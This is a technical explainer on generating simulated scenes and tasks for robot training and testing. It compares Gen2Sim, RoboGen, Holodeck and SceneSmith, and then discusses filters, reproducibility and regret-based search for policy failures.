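When the door is closed and the gripper is half a metre from the handle, the reward is −0.5. It rises to 0 as the gripper reaches the handle. After that, only the joint term can raise the reward, adding 0.1 for each tenth of the door's range, up to a maximum reward of 1. The handle moves with the door, so the gripper has to follow it to keep the distance small. The reward has no term for closing the fingers, so the robot has to learn this by trial and error.

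The success condition is separate from the reward and depends only on the joint. The door counts as open once $q$ exceeds 0.9. If the values are in radians, as URDF requires for a revolute joint, that is about 52 degrees out of a possible 57. A robot that pushed the door open with its elbow instead of its gripper would also succeed. That seems right for an instruction to open the door, but it would be wrong for one that specified using the handle.

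Separating the reward function from the success condition also affects training. The robot earns a positive reward at every step while the door is near the open position. If the simulator ended each rollout as soon as the door counted as open, a policy could collect more reward by holding the door at 0.89 indefinitely. A sensible reward function and a correct success condition can therefore still produce the wrong behavior because of a setting elsewhere in the program.

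The relative weight of the two terms is also fairly arbitrary. The code adds a distance in metres to an angle, and for this door the two happen to be of similar size. For a drawer that slides 30 centimetres, the joint value is in metres, so the same formula would give at most 0.3 for opening it fully, less than the robot could gain by moving its gripper half a metre closer to the handle. The example is also slightly inconsistent, because the call for the gripper's position needs the name of an object and a part according to the function list, but the code provides neither.

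### How Gen2Sim trains, and what it showed

Katara and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. The robot was a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper on a mobile base. The simulator gave the policies the exact positions of all objects and joints instead of camera images. This makes learning much easier but means the policies can't run directly on a real robot.

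Gen2Sim trains the subtasks of a longer task in order. For example, when the policy for opening a door stops improving, training of the next policy starts from states close to those in which the first one finished. Each subtask therefore starts in conditions similar to those the robot will face when it runs the whole sequence. Katara and colleagues report that this approach learned long tasks on which reinforcement learning without subtasks failed. They report that the policies solved their tasks after training and support this with videos, but give no success rates.

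Katara and colleagues also tried some of Gen2Sim's results on a real robot. They rebuilt their laboratory scene in simulation, generating the rigid objects from images and choosing the most similar jointed objects from PartNet-Mobility. They trained a policy there and then had the real arm repeat the recorded joint movements. The arm completed the tasks, though they do not say how many attempts it took. Because it was replaying a recording, it could not have reacted if someone had moved an object. The test shows that some simulated movements work in reality, but it does not show that the policy transfers, which they leave to future work.

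### RoboGen and the bowl of soup

RoboGen leaves more decisions to the language model and covers a wider range of tasks, including walking and shaping soft materials. Wang and colleagues use the example of heating soup in a microwave.

The process starts with a type of robot and an object drawn at random from a list of household items. The random draw keeps the tasks varied, since a language model asked repeatedly for ideas tends to return to the same few. If the draw gives a robot arm and a microwave, the prompt describes the microwave's joints and the part each one moves, here the door and a timer knob. GPT-4 then proposes that the arm put a bowl of soup in the microwave, close the door and set the timer. It also lists the bowl of soup as an extra object the task needs, and the door and knob as the working parts.

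The simulator doesn't model heat, so the task "heating soup" only requires getting the bowl, the door and the knob into the right positions. A person would accept this as a reasonable stand-in, but the task's name describes more than the simulation includes.

The microwave comes from PartNet-Mobility, with its joints already labelled. The bowl comes from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models. RoboGen converts the description of the wanted object into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the models whose descriptions have the most similar lists. Because Objaverse's labels are sometimes wrong, a vision-language model then captions a picture of each candidate, and GPT-4 decides from the caption whether the object suits the task. This check can catch a bathtub mislabelled as a bowl, but it can't show whether a lid comes off, because fixed and removable lids look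 the same in a picture.

GPT-4 next chooses the objects' sizes, which must be realistic and consistent with one another so that the bowl fits inside the microwave. Wang and colleagues tested these steps by removing them and having a vision-language model score how well the rendered scene matched its description. The scores fell without the check on retrieved objects, and fell much further without the chosen sizes, because objects in these collections often come at arbitrary scales.

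Each joint also needs a starting angle that suits the task, since a robot can't learn to open a door that is already open. GPT-4 sets these angles from the task description and the list of joints.

In the last step, GPT-4 gives coordinates for each object, under instructions to avoid overlaps, and specifies any special relationship the task requires, such as a document starting inside a safe. In the soup task, the bowl has to start outside the microwave, within the arm's reach. The sizes and positions for the soup scene come from one of the prompts, so they show the output Wang and colleagues wanted from GPT-4. Like the microwave-door reward in Gen2Sim, they are little evidence of how often GPT-4 succeeds by itself.

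### A learning method for each subtask

To heat the soup, the arm has to open the door, pick up the bowl, put it inside, close the door and turn the knob. GPT-4 divides tasks like this into short subtasks, and chooses one of three methods for each:

- Motion planning finds a path to a target position that avoids collisions. RoboGen uses it for reaching, grasping and releasing. To take hold of the door, the program picks a random point on its surface, plans a path there and moves the gripper forward until it makes contact. The gripper is a suction cup, so the program doesn't have to work out where fingers would fit.
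- Reinforcement learning is for movements in continuous contact with an object, such as swinging the door or turning the knob. GPT-4 writes the reward, using positions and joint angles from the simulator much as in Gen2Sim.
- Trajectory optimisation is for soft materials such as dough. The simulator calculates how a small change in each action would affect the final shape, and the program adjusts the whole sequence of actions to bring that shape closer to a target.

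The soup task does not need trajectory optimisation, because the bowl and its contents are a single rigid model. The soup can't spill, so the robot could tip the bowl on its side and still complete the task unless the reward or success check depends on the bowl's orientation.

The choice of method makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues allowed only reinforcement learning, the robot failed at most of the tasks in their comparison. Getting the gripper onto the right part of an object takes a long time to learn by trial and error, but a planner can do it immediately.

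Learning is unreliable even with the right method, so RoboGen runs each subtask eight times and starts the next one from the best end state. For example, if one run leaves the door wide open and seven leave it shut, the robot learns to put the bowl inside starting with the door open.

Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of only 0.25 for one task, opening a microwave door. If eight runs each have a 25% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%. Continuing from a successful run is therefore a good way to obtain a demonstration of the whole task. But a completed soup task doesn't show that the robot can heat soup reliably, because the later subtasks never started from a failed attempt at an earlier one.

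### Faults and success rates

Wang and colleagues inspected 155 generated tasks and found scene faults in 13 and subtask or reward faults in 6. If no task had both kinds, 12% were faulty.

Nine of the 13 scene faults were assets that lacked a function the task needed. A caption can't catch this kind of error because the object looks right. In two more cases, the joints were in the wrong state, and in the other two, the parts named in the task did not match those of the asset. So most of the scene faults came from the limits of the 3D models, and few came from GPT-4's arrangement of them. A better language model would help only if it could tell what an asset can do, for instance by moving each joint in the simulator before proposing a task.

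Wang and colleagues also report that the robot's average success rate was 0.774 over 69 tasks, all of which had correct subtasks and rewards. If the two samples were comparable, combining them would suggest that a newly generated task has roughly a 68% chance of being sound and then being learned in a given run. This is only a rough estimate, because Wang and colleagues did not design the samples to be combined. It is broadly similar to the result in GenSim2's comparison, where RoboGen solved 58% of single-step tasks.

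The sound and faulty tasks may also not be fully separated. "Open Window Halfway" and "Unfold Chair" are in the list of faults but also have success rates. These could be different versions with the same names. If not, the robot was succeeding at tasks that the inspection had marked as faulty.

People counted the faults by inspection, without using a robot. The success rate comes from training runs, but a person watched a video of each run to decide whether it had succeeded. This was probably safer than using a generated success check, which can contain the same mistake as the generated reward, but it makes the result hard to reproduce at scale. Wang and colleagues say that checking whether large numbers of learned skills match their descriptions remains an unsolved problem for RoboGen.

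A fault rate of 12% may be tolerable for producing training data. Gen2Sim, RoboGen and similar pipelines also usually lack a way to reproduce a task exactly or to record which earlier task it came from, according to *RoboPlayground* (2026), a paper on letting users write robot evaluations in ordinary language.

Neither of RoboGen's figures shows that a skill would work on a real robot. A scene can pass inspection even if its door swings far too easily, and a policy trained in that scene can succeed every time in simulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this sim-to-real gap as a limitation, and expect better physics simulation and more varied training conditions to narrow it.

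## How do Holodeck and SceneSmith furnish whole rooms?

RoboGen has GPT-4 write coordinates for the few objects a task needs. A furnished room contains dozens of objects, and each one must fit inside the walls, avoid overlapping the others, and be where a person would expect it. Holodeck uses a solver to choose the exact positions. SceneSmith (2026) instead has a newer model write the coordinates, gives it tools to check them, and then repairs the room in a physics simulator.

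### Floor plans, doors and 51,464 assets

Holodeck starts from a short description, such as "apartment for a researcher with a cat", and runs four modules in order. Each module sends GPT-4 a prompt with a task description, the required format and one worked example, and ordinary code turns the answer into geometry for the AI2-THOR simulator. Yang and colleagues report that each room costs about $0.20 and takes about three minutes on a laptop.

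The first module draws the floor plan. Every room is a rectangle with sides of three to eight metres, and GPT-4 writes the corner coordinates. GPT-4 also describes the floor and walls, and Holodeck matches each description to the closest of 236 materials using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.

The second module adds doors and windows. Where two rooms share a wall, GPT-4 can choose a door, an empty frame or no wall, and at least one door must lead outside. The prompt has no rule about which rooms people should have to walk through to reach another. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) shows a hotel generated by Holodeck where the kitchen can only be reached through a bathroom.

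The third module selects objects. Its prompt requests at least ten kinds of large object for each room, plus small ones to go on top of them, and GPT-4 gives every large object a description and a size, such as a cat tower measuring 60 × 60 × 180 centimetres. Holodeck then searches a library of 51,464 assets, nearly all from Objaverse. It gives each asset a score

$$M = 100\,V + T - 10\,S$$

and takes the highest. $V$ is CLIP's score for how well pictures of the asset match the description, $T$ is the similarity between the asset's own description and the requested one, and $S$ is the average difference in width, depth and height. GPT-4V had already labelled the assets from four views each. The labels include an estimated mass, whether the object belongs on the floor, a wall, the ceiling or another object, and which side is the front. Without the last of these, Holodeck could not turn a sofa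 towards a television.

### Ten relations and a 30-second search

The fourth module arranges the furniture. GPT-4 describes the arrangement using ten relations:

| Type | Relations |
|---|---|
| Global | edge, middle |
| Distance | near (50 to 150 cm), far (at least 150 cm) |
| Position | in front of, side of, above, on top of |
| Alignment | centre aligned |
| Rotation | face to |

The relation "above" is for objects on walls, and "on top of" is for small objects. The other eight are for furniture on the floor. Each piece of floor furniture must be at the edge or in the middle of the room, and can have any number of further relations to pieces earlier in the list. The first piece, called the anchor, has no further relations because no piece comes before it. In a bedroom, the anchor is usually the bed.

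All ten relations are soft constraints, so a layout can break some of them and still be valid. The two hard constraints are that objects must not overlap and must stay inside the room. Holodeck leaves out an object rather than break either one.

The program lays a grid over the floor and allows each object four rotations, a quarter turn apart. It then runs a depth-first search, placing objects one at a time, starting with the anchor. When it reaches a dead end or completes a layout, it goes back to an earlier object and tries another position. After 30 seconds, it returns the layout that satisfies the most relations.

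Suppose a bedroom is 4 metres wide and 3 metres deep, with grid points 25 centimetres apart. That gives 221 points and 884 possible placements for each object, or more than 600 billion combinations for four objects. The search can't try them all, but it can abandon a branch as soon as an object overlaps another or crosses a wall. The table shows relations that GPT-4 might plausibly write, and two layouts the search might find. Positions are the centres of the objects in metres, measured from the south-west corner, and distances run from centre to centre.

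| Object (size in m) | Relations | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed (1.5 × 2) | edge | (0.75, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Nightstand A (0.5 × 0.5) | edge; near bed; side of bed | (1.75, 2.75) | (1, 2.75) |
| Nightstand B (0.5 × 0.5) | edge; near bed; side of bed | (2.25, 2.75) | (3, 2.75) |
| Wardrobe (1 × 0.5) | edge; far from bed; in front of bed; face to bed | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 0.25) |

In layout 1, the bed is in the north-west corner with its head against the north wall. Nightstand A fits on the open side, 1.25 metres from the bed's centre. The other side of the bed touches the wall, so nightstand B has to go beyond nightstand A, 1.68 metres from the bed, which is too far to count as near. The layout breaks no hard constraint and satisfies 10 of the 11 relations.

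The search goes back and moves the bed to the middle of the north wall. A nightstand now fits on each side, 1.25 metres away, and the wardrobe stands opposite at 1.75 metres. This layout satisfies all 11 relations, so Holodeck would return it. It leaves only half a metre between the wardrobe and the foot of the bed, because none of the relations describes how much space a person or robot needs.

In Holodeck, GPT-4 chooses which small objects go on a piece of furniture, such as plates on a table, but an AI2-THOR function places them at random points on the surface, so a plate can end up far from any chair.

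### What people thought of the layouts

Yang and colleagues compared layouts built from the relations with three simpler ways of arranging the same objects: using coordinates and rotations written directly by GPT-4, placing objects at random without collisions, and putting everything along the walls. People ranked top-down pictures of the four versions, considering collisions, objects outside the room, reachable space and realism.

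The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank. Scores could range from 0.25, for a method that always came last, to 1, for a method that always came first. Ranking the pictures at random would have given every method an average of about 0.52.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Relations and search | 0.706 |
| Everything along the walls | 0.645 |
| Random, without collisions | 0.369 |
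| Coordinates from GPT-4 | 0.364 |

GPT-4, one of the best language models available in 2023, could state that nightstands go beside a bed, but rooms built from the coordinates it wrote ranked no better than random ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rank to objects outside the walls and to overlapping objects, which the random method could not produce. GPT-4's coordinates may still have reflected some sense of how rooms look, because even a sensible arrangement would have ranked badly with a chair stuck through the table.

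Placing everything along the walls, a rule that needs no language model, scored close to Holodeck's full method overall and matched it in kitchens. "Edge" is also labeled the most important constraint in the full method's prompt. Much of Holodeck's advantage over random placement may therefore come from putting furniture against the walls, with the other relations adding a smaller improvement.

In a separate comparison, people preferred Holodeck's homes to ProcTHOR's 64.4% of the time, although both systems could use the same assets. Holodeck also produced types of rooms that ProcTHOR had no rules for. It did less well with restaurants, which need a more complex layout, and with places such as dental offices, which need objects missing from the asset library, such as an X-ray machine.

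### Do better layouts train better policies?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether Holodeck's scenes help a robot find objects in unfamiliar kinds of rooms. Two professional artists built ten test scenes: two offices, two daycare centres, two music rooms, two gyms and two arcades. The robot's policy had already trained for about 400 million steps in ProcTHOR's houses, where it learned to find 16 kinds of objects. The test scenes contained 92 kinds, including pianos and treadmills.

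Without further training, the policy succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, about the same as moving at random (3.7%). Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy on Holodeck's scenes and another on scenes where ProcTHOR's rules had arranged similar objects chosen by Holodeck. The copy trained on Holodeck's scenes succeeded 20.4% of the time, and the other 17.0%.

Most of the gain therefore came with the new objects and the extra training, whose effects this experiment can't separate. Holodeck's layouts added 3.4 percentage points to the success rate on average. They added between 5 and 7 points in the office, daycare centre and music room, but slightly reduced success in the gym and arcade. There were only two test scenes of each kind, so this is modest evidence that the layouts helped.

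A later experiment in *SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) gives stronger support. The researchers used houses from their own generator to train the part of a navigation policy that decides where to search, then tested the policy in 36 scanned real homes. It succeeded in 35.3% of attempts on average, compared with 29.7% for an untrained version, and also did better than a policy trained on an equal number of real scans. Most of the advantage over real scans disappeared when the policy was trained in the same generated rooms with the furniture scattered at random. One reason is that randomly placed furniture often splits the floor into separate areas, so the policy can search only part of the house during training.

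The effect almost disappeared when they fine-tuned a different policy that had already trained on real scans. That policy succeeded on unfamiliar goals in real homes 48.6% of the time after fine-tuning on the realistic layouts, 48.2% after fine-tuning on the scattered ones and 48.3% with no fine-tuning. Realistic layouts seem to matter most when a policy has not yet learned how homes are organised.

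### SceneSmith's designer, critic and orchestrator

SceneSmith builds a house in stages, starting with the floor plan and then adding furniture, wall-mounted objects, ceiling-mounted objects and finally small objects. Three agents share the work at each stage, all running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

The *designer* chooses objects and places them. It positions furniture by writing an $x$ position, a $y$ position and an angle, the same method that worked badly in Holodeck's study. But it also receives pictures of the room with a coordinate grid, a label on each object and an arrow showing which way the object faces. It has tools for calculations that language models often get wrong. One calculates how far to rotate a chair to face a table. Another slides an object towards its target until the two would collide, then moves it back slightly.

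The *critic* scores the room from 0 to 10 on qualities such as realism, function and how well it follows the prompt, and explains what is wrong. It can inspect the scene but not change it. The *orchestrator* decides whether to send the room back to the designer, accept it or undo the last changes. In one pharmacy, for example, the designer's additions lowered the critic's score, so the orchestrator restored the earlier version and requested a different approach.

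One of the tools checks whether a robot can move around the room. It treats the robot as a disc, enlarges every piece of furniture by the disc's radius, shrinks the floor by the same amount, and tests whether the remaining floor is a single connected area. The bedroom above would fail for the Rainbow RB-Y1, a two-armed mobile robot that needs about 35 centimetres of clearance on each side. The robot can't fit through the half-metre gap between the wardrobe and the bed, so it could reach only one side of the room. The tool would report two separate areas and list the furniture blocking the way, and the designer could then move the wardrobe.

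SceneSmith also makes most of its own assets. An image model draws the requested object, a second model cuts it out of the background, and a third turns it into a mesh. The pipeline then divides the mesh into convex pieces for calculating contacts. A vision-language model estimates the object's mass and main material, and the material determines its friction. Objects with moving parts come from the ArtVIP library, because Pfaff and colleagues found generated joints too unreliable.

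A vision-language model also compares each asset with the request. In one case, it rejected a media console that came with a television attached, because a robot could not have picked up the television separately. For the same reason, the pipeline splits a request for a fruit bowl into a bowl and several pieces of fruit. It then drops the fruit into the bowl in simulation and tries again with any piece that falls out.

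### Removing overlaps and letting objects fall

The designer's coordinates don't have to be exact, because the pipeline repairs them afterwards. It first removes overlaps by moving objects as little as possible. If $p_0$ contains the original positions of all the objects and $p$ the corrected ones, the program solves

$$\min_{p}\ \lVert p - p_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(i,j) \ge \epsilon \ \text{ for every pair } i \ne j.$$

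Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the surfaces of objects $i$ and $j$, which is negative when they overlap, and $\epsilon$ is a hundredth of a millimetre. If two books on a shelf overlap by 2 centimetres, moving only one book would give a squared distance of 4, while moving each by 1 centimetre gives $1 + 1 = 2$, so the program moves both. It keeps every object's rotation fixed, since a slight tilt could make an object topple in the next step.

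The pipeline then turns on gravity in Drake, a physics simulator, and lets everything settle, so a vase hovering just above a table drops onto it. If a bookcase tips over or a cup ends up on the floor, the pipeline deletes it. The two steps run after the furniture stage, again for the small objects on each piece of furniture, and once more for all the small objects together.

With this order of work, later stages can't always correct mistakes made in earlier ones. In one example from Pfaff and colleagues, a plant was left on the floor beside its stand because the program didn't recognise the top of the stand as a surface.

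### How the rooms compare

Pfaff and colleagues generated 179 rooms and 31 houses with both systems. They counted an object as colliding if it overlapped another by more than a millimetre. They counted it as stable if it moved less than a centimetre and turned less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) during five seconds of simulated gravity.

| Measure | Holodeck, rooms | SceneSmith, rooms | Holodeck, houses | SceneSmith, houses |
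|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects per scene | 23.0 | 71.1 | 81.3 | 214.1 |
| Objects colliding | 12.3% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Objects stable | 31.9% | 95.6% | 17.9% | 79.8% |
| Requested relations between objects satisfied | 16.8% | 67.6% | 30.1% | 76.6% |

People also found SceneSmith's room more realistic in 88.6% of direct comparisons with Holodeck's. The better model alone doesn't explain SceneSmith's advantage, because Holodeck scored slightly lower than before when Pfaff and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2. It satisfied 15.6% of the requested relations, and 27.4% of its objects were stable.

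The physical comparison is less even than it looks in the table. Pfaff and colleagues had to add collision shapes and physical properties to the rooms from Holodeck and the other baselines before simulating them, and they gave every object the density of water. Holodeck does create collision shapes and estimate masses for its assets, but for use in AI2-THOR. SceneSmith had also already let its objects settle under gravity in Drake, the simulator used for the test, and deleted those that fell. Holodeck's rooms had not gone through either step. Even so, Holodeck's objects moved 93 centimetres on average, much further than a centimetre's drop onto a table, although a few that flew across the room may account for much of that average.

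Liu and colleagues tested Holodeck independently, with a different simulator and a small open model in place of GPT-4. They counted an object as stable if it moved no more than 10 centimetres, and found 35.1% of objects stable, close to Pfaff and colleagues' figure. They also found that 32.7% of objects collided and that 78% of rooms contained at least one collision. Although Holodeck has a hard constraint against overlaps, it sometimes puts several copies of an asset at the same point, which they identify as one cause of the collisions.

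Agents do not guarantee a sound room either. In the same tests, SAGE, a newer system with agents that review its scenes, also had collisions in 78% of its rooms. Its agent spent most of its tool calls adding objects and seldom moved one it had placed. Liu and colleagues' generator samples a picture of each furniture group, copies the arrangement into 3D and corrects the geometry. It produced no collisions, and 75.3% of its objects were stable. When they replaced the pictures with positions written by the small model, the rooms got worse on every measure, which suggests that writing coordinates is still hard for models without SceneSmith's scale and feedback.

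SceneSmith's critic contributes less than you would expect from its role in the design. People judged the full system's room more realistic than one made without the critic in only 51.8% of comparisons. That is close enough to an even split to be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The critic's clearest effect is to add objects. With the critic, rooms had 71.1 objects instead of 54.0 and cost $13.98 instead of $4.24, while collisions and stability hardly changed.

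Generated assets mattered more. When Pfaff and colleagues replaced them with a fixed library, people preferred the full system 63.8% of the time and collisions rose to 7.4%. The physical results stayed good when they removed the critic, the pictures or the special placement tools, so the two repair steps, overlap removal and settling, probably account for much of the stability. However, they did not test a version without those steps.

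### Why a convincing room can still be unusable

People in these studies judged rooms by looking at them. That is nearly enough to tell whether a room suits a navigation policy, which has to recognise objects and find a clear path. A robot arm also needs a drawer that opens, a handle it can reach, and enough space above a cup to lift it, and rooms that look identical in a picture can differ in all of these.

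In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how often this matters. They extended Holodeck's pipeline to generate 110,000 scenes, including museums and cat cafés, and tested them in MuJoCo, a simulator designed to model contact and forces. After letting each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds, they checked whether objects stayed still, whether any objects overlapped, whether an upward force could lift loose objects by at least 5 centimetres, and whether drawers and doors could move through at least 70% of their range.

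The scenes did well on three of the four tests, with pass rates of 94.9% for stability, 93.7% for overlaps and 99.6% for lifting. The stability result is close to SceneSmith's, though the tests differ. It suggests that many of Holodeck's unstable objects need only the settling step that its pipeline lacks. But the pass rate for moving joints was 65.2%, compared with 99.1% in 120 hand-made rooms. Kim and colleagues inspected the failures and found that most came from the layout, not the simulator. For example, a table in front of a refrigerator can stop its door from opening, even if the refrigerator looks right and its hinges work.

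Holodeck's relations don't prevent furniture from blocking a cabinet door, because "near" and "in front of" describe where an object is, not the space its door needs to open. Kim and colleagues say they arranged the large furniture to keep the routes between doors clear. A layout can therefore suit a robot that only drives through the room and still leave a cabinet unable to open.

Placing objects in a furnished room can also make them harder to grasp. Kim and colleagues calculated millions of possible grasps for their objects, testing each object by itself. Once the objects were on tables and shelves, many had few grasps left that did not make the gripper collide with something else. A book that is easy to hold in empty space can be almost impossible to pick up when it lies flat on a table, because the fingers can't get underneath. Favouring grasps near the centre of the fingertips made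 the grip more secure, but low shelves and obstacles in the gripper's path still caused failures.

Even a room that passes all these tests may lack an object in its description. In one SceneSmith room, the prompt specified a mini fridge, but the object retrieved from the library was a storage cabinet of roughly the right shape. The cabinet has a door that opens and would pass the joint test, but a policy told to open the mini fridge would have no fridge to open.

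## What changes when generated environments are used to look for failures?

The storage cabinet that replaced the mini fridge would do little harm in training, since a robot can still practise opening its door, but it would make a test invalid. A test is valid only if it is physically possible, matches its instruction and has a correct success check. A genuine failure is a policy's failure on a valid test. Failure search means choosing or generating tests to find genuine failures.

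A pipeline that generates training environments can also be used to look for failures, though most of its stages then serve a different purpose. Pfaff and colleagues built a test pipeline around SceneSmith in which a language model turns a task description, such as "find a fruit and place it on the table", into a varied set of scene prompts. SceneSmith builds the rooms, a policy attempts the task in each one, and another agent judges the result.

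| Stage | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Task proposal | Offers varied tasks that the robot can learn | Offers tasks the robot will meet in use, or ones aimed at a suspected weakness |
| Assets | Can tolerate small errors, which add variety | Must have every part and property the instruction depends on |
| Placement | Changes at random between rollouts | Must be recorded exactly |
| Task code | Guides learning through the reward | Decides the result through the success check |
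| Solver | Produces demonstrations | Shows that the task can be done |
| Filter | Discards whatever the solver can't finish | Separates impossible tasks from unsolved ones |
| Library | Keeps programs for reuse | Keeps exact scenes, results and rejected tests |

### Turning the soup task into a test

In RoboGen's soup task, Wang and colleagues have the arm set the microwave's timer for "an appropriate heating duration". During training, the reward function determines how far the knob should turn. During testing, the policy receives only the instruction, so the instruction has to name a setting, such as two minutes. The success check then has to cover the whole instruction: the bowl is inside and upright, the door is shut, the knob points to two minutes, and the gripper has let go. The test doesn't need a reward, because the policy's parameters stay fixed.

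The starting state needs a check too. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 could not always tell whether a joint angle of zero meant that a door was open or closed. If a "close the window" task starts with the window closed, training on it wastes some computing time, but when the task is used as a test, every policy passes, including one that never moves. Running the success check before the rollout catches this error. Pfaff and colleagues had their judging agent assess the starting state of every scene as well as the final one.

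RoboGen also makes training scenes more varied by adding objects that suit the setting but have no role in the task, such as a lamp and an office chair in a task about putting away a toy. In the soup test, an extra bowl would make "the bowl" ambiguous, and a jug in front of the microwave would make the task harder, so the tester has to choose such objects deliberately, or at least record them.

A larger change is in the rollout. RoboGen tries each subtask eight times and continues from the best result, but a test has to run from beginning to end with the policy's mistakes left in. Suppose each try at each of five subtasks has an independent 80% chance of success, provided the previous subtask succeeded. The policy will almost certainly complete the sequence with eight tries per subtask, but with one try per subtask it will do so $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time.

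For another person to repeat the soup test and understand its result, the tester would need to save:

- the finished scene, including the asset files, sizes, masses, friction, joint angles and positions
- the instruction, the success check and the time limit
- the robot, gripper, camera positions, lighting and background
- the versions of the policy and simulator, and their random seeds
- the state of the scene throughout the rollout, and events such as which object the gripper touched first
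- the prompt, language model and settings that produced the test
- every rejected test, with the reason for rejecting it

Reproducing a failure requires a saved copy of the finished scene. The prompt isn't enough, because the same prompt can produce a different kitchen the next day. A GenSim program isn't enough either, because it places the objects in new positions for each rollout.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test framework that keeps several of these items separate. A scene is a list of objects with their positions and orientations, and a task adds an instruction. The framework adds the robot, policy, cameras, lighting and background only when the test runs, so the same task can test another robot or show the effect of moving one camera. The framework also logs events that a success rate does not show. In one successful rollout, the policy first put an orange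 in the bin, although the instruction did not call for it.

Rerunning a policy in the same saved scene may not give the same result. Some policies choose their actions partly at random, and small numerical differences in the simulator can decide whether a bowl slips. The verdict can also vary. Pfaff and colleagues' agent judges by inspecting object positions and rendered images instead of applying a fixed rule. This lets it handle open-ended tasks but, as they acknowledge, makes its verdicts less repeatable. Saving the full record of the rollout at least lets someone judge the same events again.

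### What a solvability filter removes

Training pipelines routinely discard tasks or starting positions that their solver can't handle. *MimicGen* (2023) describes a system that adapts a few human demonstrations to many new object positions and keeps only the attempts that succeed, a filter the paper calls "naive". The loss usually matters little in training, because the system can generate another attempt. But a test set made the same way is likely to lack hard scenes, because the filter keeps the scenes that suited the solver.

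The bias can be small. The team behind *MESA* (2026), a framework for testing how robot policies generalise, compared the object positions in its MimicGen data with those the simulator had originally drawn. Within each tile of the work area, the frequencies differed from an unbiased distribution by at most about 15%. With a weaker solver or harder tasks, though, it can be much larger. *SkillMimicGen* (2024) gives the share of attempts in which two solvers succeeded at fitting a square nut onto a peg, with three increasingly wide ranges of starting positions:

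| Solver | Narrow range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MimicGen | 73.7% | 48.9% | 31.8% |
| SkillGen, a later method | 99.8% | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Suppose a tester draws equal numbers of scenes from the three ranges and keeps those that the solver completes. The widest range would make up 21% of the test set with MimicGen as the solver and 31% with SkillGen. If a policy fails in 10% of scenes from the narrowest range, 30% from the middle one and 50% from the widest, its true failure rate is 30%, but the measured rate would be 24.6% with MimicGen and 29.1% with SkillGen. The real bias would probably be larger, because this calculation assumes that the discarded scenes in each range are no harder for the policy than the ones kept.

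SkillGen's results also suggest that most of the scenes on which MimicGen failed could be solved. In robotics, a solver's failure rarely proves that a task is impossible. RoboGen's motion planner, for instance, builds paths from randomly sampled points, so it may miss a path that exists.

Other fields have better solvers for this purpose. *Anchor* (2026) describes a generator of planning tasks for AI agents that uses a constraint solver, a program that can prove a set of requirements has no solution. The generator accepted 300 tasks and logged 732 rejected sets of parameters, 275 of them rejected before the solver ran. A robot tester could keep a similar log with a third category for unresolved tests, which a better solver or a person could try later.

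The tester can also compare what the filter kept with what it removed. *RealSWE* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for coding agents, compares 381 selected tasks with 848 excluded ones. The selected tasks were no easier, no smaller and no more concentrated in a few software projects than the excluded ones. For the soup test, the tester might compare the number of objects on the counter, the bowl's distance from the robot and the width of the microwave.

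A pipeline can also filter out scenarios before any solver runs. In *ReGen*, a language model proposed driving scenarios and another step turned them into simulations, which worked about 80% of the time. Most of the unsuccessful attempts came from constraints that required several conditions to hold at once. The pipeline therefore lost mainly complicated scenarios, which are probably among the more useful ones for finding failures.

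### Regret as a search objective

A search for failures needs a score to decide which tests to keep or vary. If that score is the policy's failure rate, the search can maximise it by generating impossible tasks, such as putting a bowl in a microwave that is too narrow for it.

Regret avoids this problem by comparing the policy with a reference solver, which is a planner, scripted expert or other agent that can show that a task is possible. For a policy $\pi$, a reference solver $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a test with settings $\theta$,

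$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U_\theta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - U_\theta(\pi),$$

where $U_\theta$ is the expected return, the total reward over a rollout. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, regret is the solver's success rate minus the policy's. The table applies this to five versions of the soup task and compares it with two other scores. The success rates are invented, and $p$ is the policy's.

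| Version of the task | Solver | Policy, $p$ | $1-p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave already open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microwave closed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Microwave closed, jug in the way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bowl too wide for the microwave | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but too hard for the solver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score $p(1-p)$ estimates how much a policy would gain from training on a task. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the chance that the policy gets a successful attempt to learn from, $p$, multiplied by its room to improve, $1-p$. The score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. It is zero for the jug version because the policy never succeeds and so gets no useful feedback. A failure search would rank that version first because the policy always fails and the solver shows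 that the task is possible.

The idea comes from research on training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied training in which a developer supplies an environment with adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm picks the settings. They linked different ways of picking the settings to older rules for decisions under uncertainty. Choosing settings at random corresponds to treating all possibilities as equally likely, an idea they trace to Laplace. Training against the worst environment corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Regret, the amount by which a result falls short of what was achievable, comes from Leonard Savage, whose rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

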